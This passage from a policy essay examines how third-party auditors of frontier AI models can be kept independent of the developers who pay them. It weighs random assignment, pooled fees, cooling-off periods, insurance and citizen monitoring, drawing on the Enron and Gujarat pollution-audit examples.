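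Supporters of IVOs argue that neither governments nor companies can verify AI safety alone. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, says that governments can't keep pace with the technology and companies can't be relied on to evaluate their own models. Fathom would have the government decide what counts as safe enough and license private experts to check whether a model meets that standard. These experts would test the model with their own tools as well as read the company's paperwork.

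Competition is supposed to keep the auditors good. In what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets," developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. If one regulator uses outdated tests, another can offer better ones without waiting for a new law. Private firms can probably also match AI companies' salaries more easily than a government agency can.

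The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations each time they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite having a famous name to protect, and a new AI audit firm would have much less of a reputation to lose. Andersen's collapse also came too late to help Enron's shareholders.

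### Hiring your own referee

The Institute for Law & AI objects that an auditor who depends on a developer for work has a financial reason to be lenient. Even if every auditor is honest, a developer can get a lenient audit by choosing the one with the lowest standards, as some governments do with election observers. Suppose four of five licensed auditors would report a certain weakness in a developer's safeguards. If the developer knows their habits, it can hire the fifth every year, and the weakness will never appear in a report.

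The fee can influence an auditor even after it has been chosen. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are only a few frontier developers, so an IVO might have three clients and lose a third of its income if it upset one of them. A rule against paying for good results doesn't help much here, because the auditor would still worry about losing next year's contract.

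Competition could then lower standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

### Taking the choice away

A public body could assign the auditors instead. If it drew lots among the five auditors each year, the developer would have a 20% chance of getting the lenient one in any given year and a 0.8% chance of getting it three years in a row. The draw would have to exclude any auditor with a conflict of interest, and it would work only if most of the auditors were strict.

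Developers could also pay into a common fund that the public body would use to pay auditors, so an auditor would not lose income by criticising a company. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors.

Good evidence for these two changes comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other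 engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

The researchers made all the changes together, and later added bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. The repeated measurements may be the hardest part to copy, because an auditor's judgement that a model's risk is acceptable can't be checked with a meter, as a chimney's emissions can. A second auditor could still rerun the tests and check the facts behind the judgement. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, though it doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

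A cooling-off period deals with jobs instead of fees. The 12-month ban that California dropped would have covered auditors who hoped to join the company they were auditing. But few people have the necessary skills, and some might refuse audit work if it closed off other jobs for a year. A narrower ban could cover only the people who lead an audit or sign the report.

Auditors also need someone to check their work. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Congress also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The Commerce Department would have a similar role to the Board's under the FRONTIER Act, and Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.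 Neither body would assign auditors or pool their fees, so a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed firm.

The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer has a better incentive to judge risk correctly than an auditor paid a fee, because it must pay for the damage if it overlooks a danger. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than that. Insurers also compete for customers, and a developer will prefer one that asks few questions and charges a low premium. Insurance might work best for ordinary damage, with assigned auditors for risks that no insurer could cover.

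### Secrets and expertise

AI companies can fairly object to much of this comparison. Anyone who can read can copy a tally sheet, but testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires specialists, and some of the results have to stay secret. Volunteers can't do that work, and a developer shouldn't let large numbers of them into its offices.

The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors in Illinois, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law demands. If candidates are that scarce, strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a developer with nobody to hire. This is a reason to train more auditors before 2028, and perhaps to let small specialist groups do parts of an audit, as the FRONTIER Act would.

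But a company can keep dangerous knowledge about its model secret and still disclose who chose the auditor, how much it paid, which requests for access it refused and how many findings it removed from the public version. When METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted key evidence, readers knew something was missing and could trust the published conclusions a little less.

### What citizen groups can do

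Citizen groups could start by watching the auditors. In Illinois, each audit report must list the people who worked on it and explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest. Unless the developer redacts the names, volunteers could keep a list of them and check every few months whether any have joined the developer. These checks would partly make up for the lack of a cooling-off period. In California, volunteers could report what they find through the state's register of auditors.

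Anyone could also compare the published reports with one another, without access to a model. If five developers each redact about a tenth of their reports and a sixth redacts half, the sixth should have to explain why. If an auditor has written 20 reports and never found a material failure, it may be lenient, or its clients may be unusually careful. The first Illinois reports won't appear until 2028, so there is time to prepare.

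Volunteers have a simpler job on 1 January 2027, when they can ask each of the six companies in the White House accord whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. They can also ask whether the auditor had worked for the company before and whether it is free to publish what it finds. A refusal to answer would give the public some information about how independent the audit is likely to be.

Election observers could also help shape the rules in California. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It requires the agency to consult civil society organisations only "as appropriate", so these groups will have to ask to be included. Observers could contribute decades of experience with questions the working groups have to answer, such as what to disclose about funding and when to refuse an assignment.

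Groups that watch auditors would have to meet the same standards. A donor to an AI safety group may own shares in a developer, and a volunteer may hope to work for one. These groups could follow election observers' example by publishing their funding and methods, and by keeping people with a stake in a company away from work on it.
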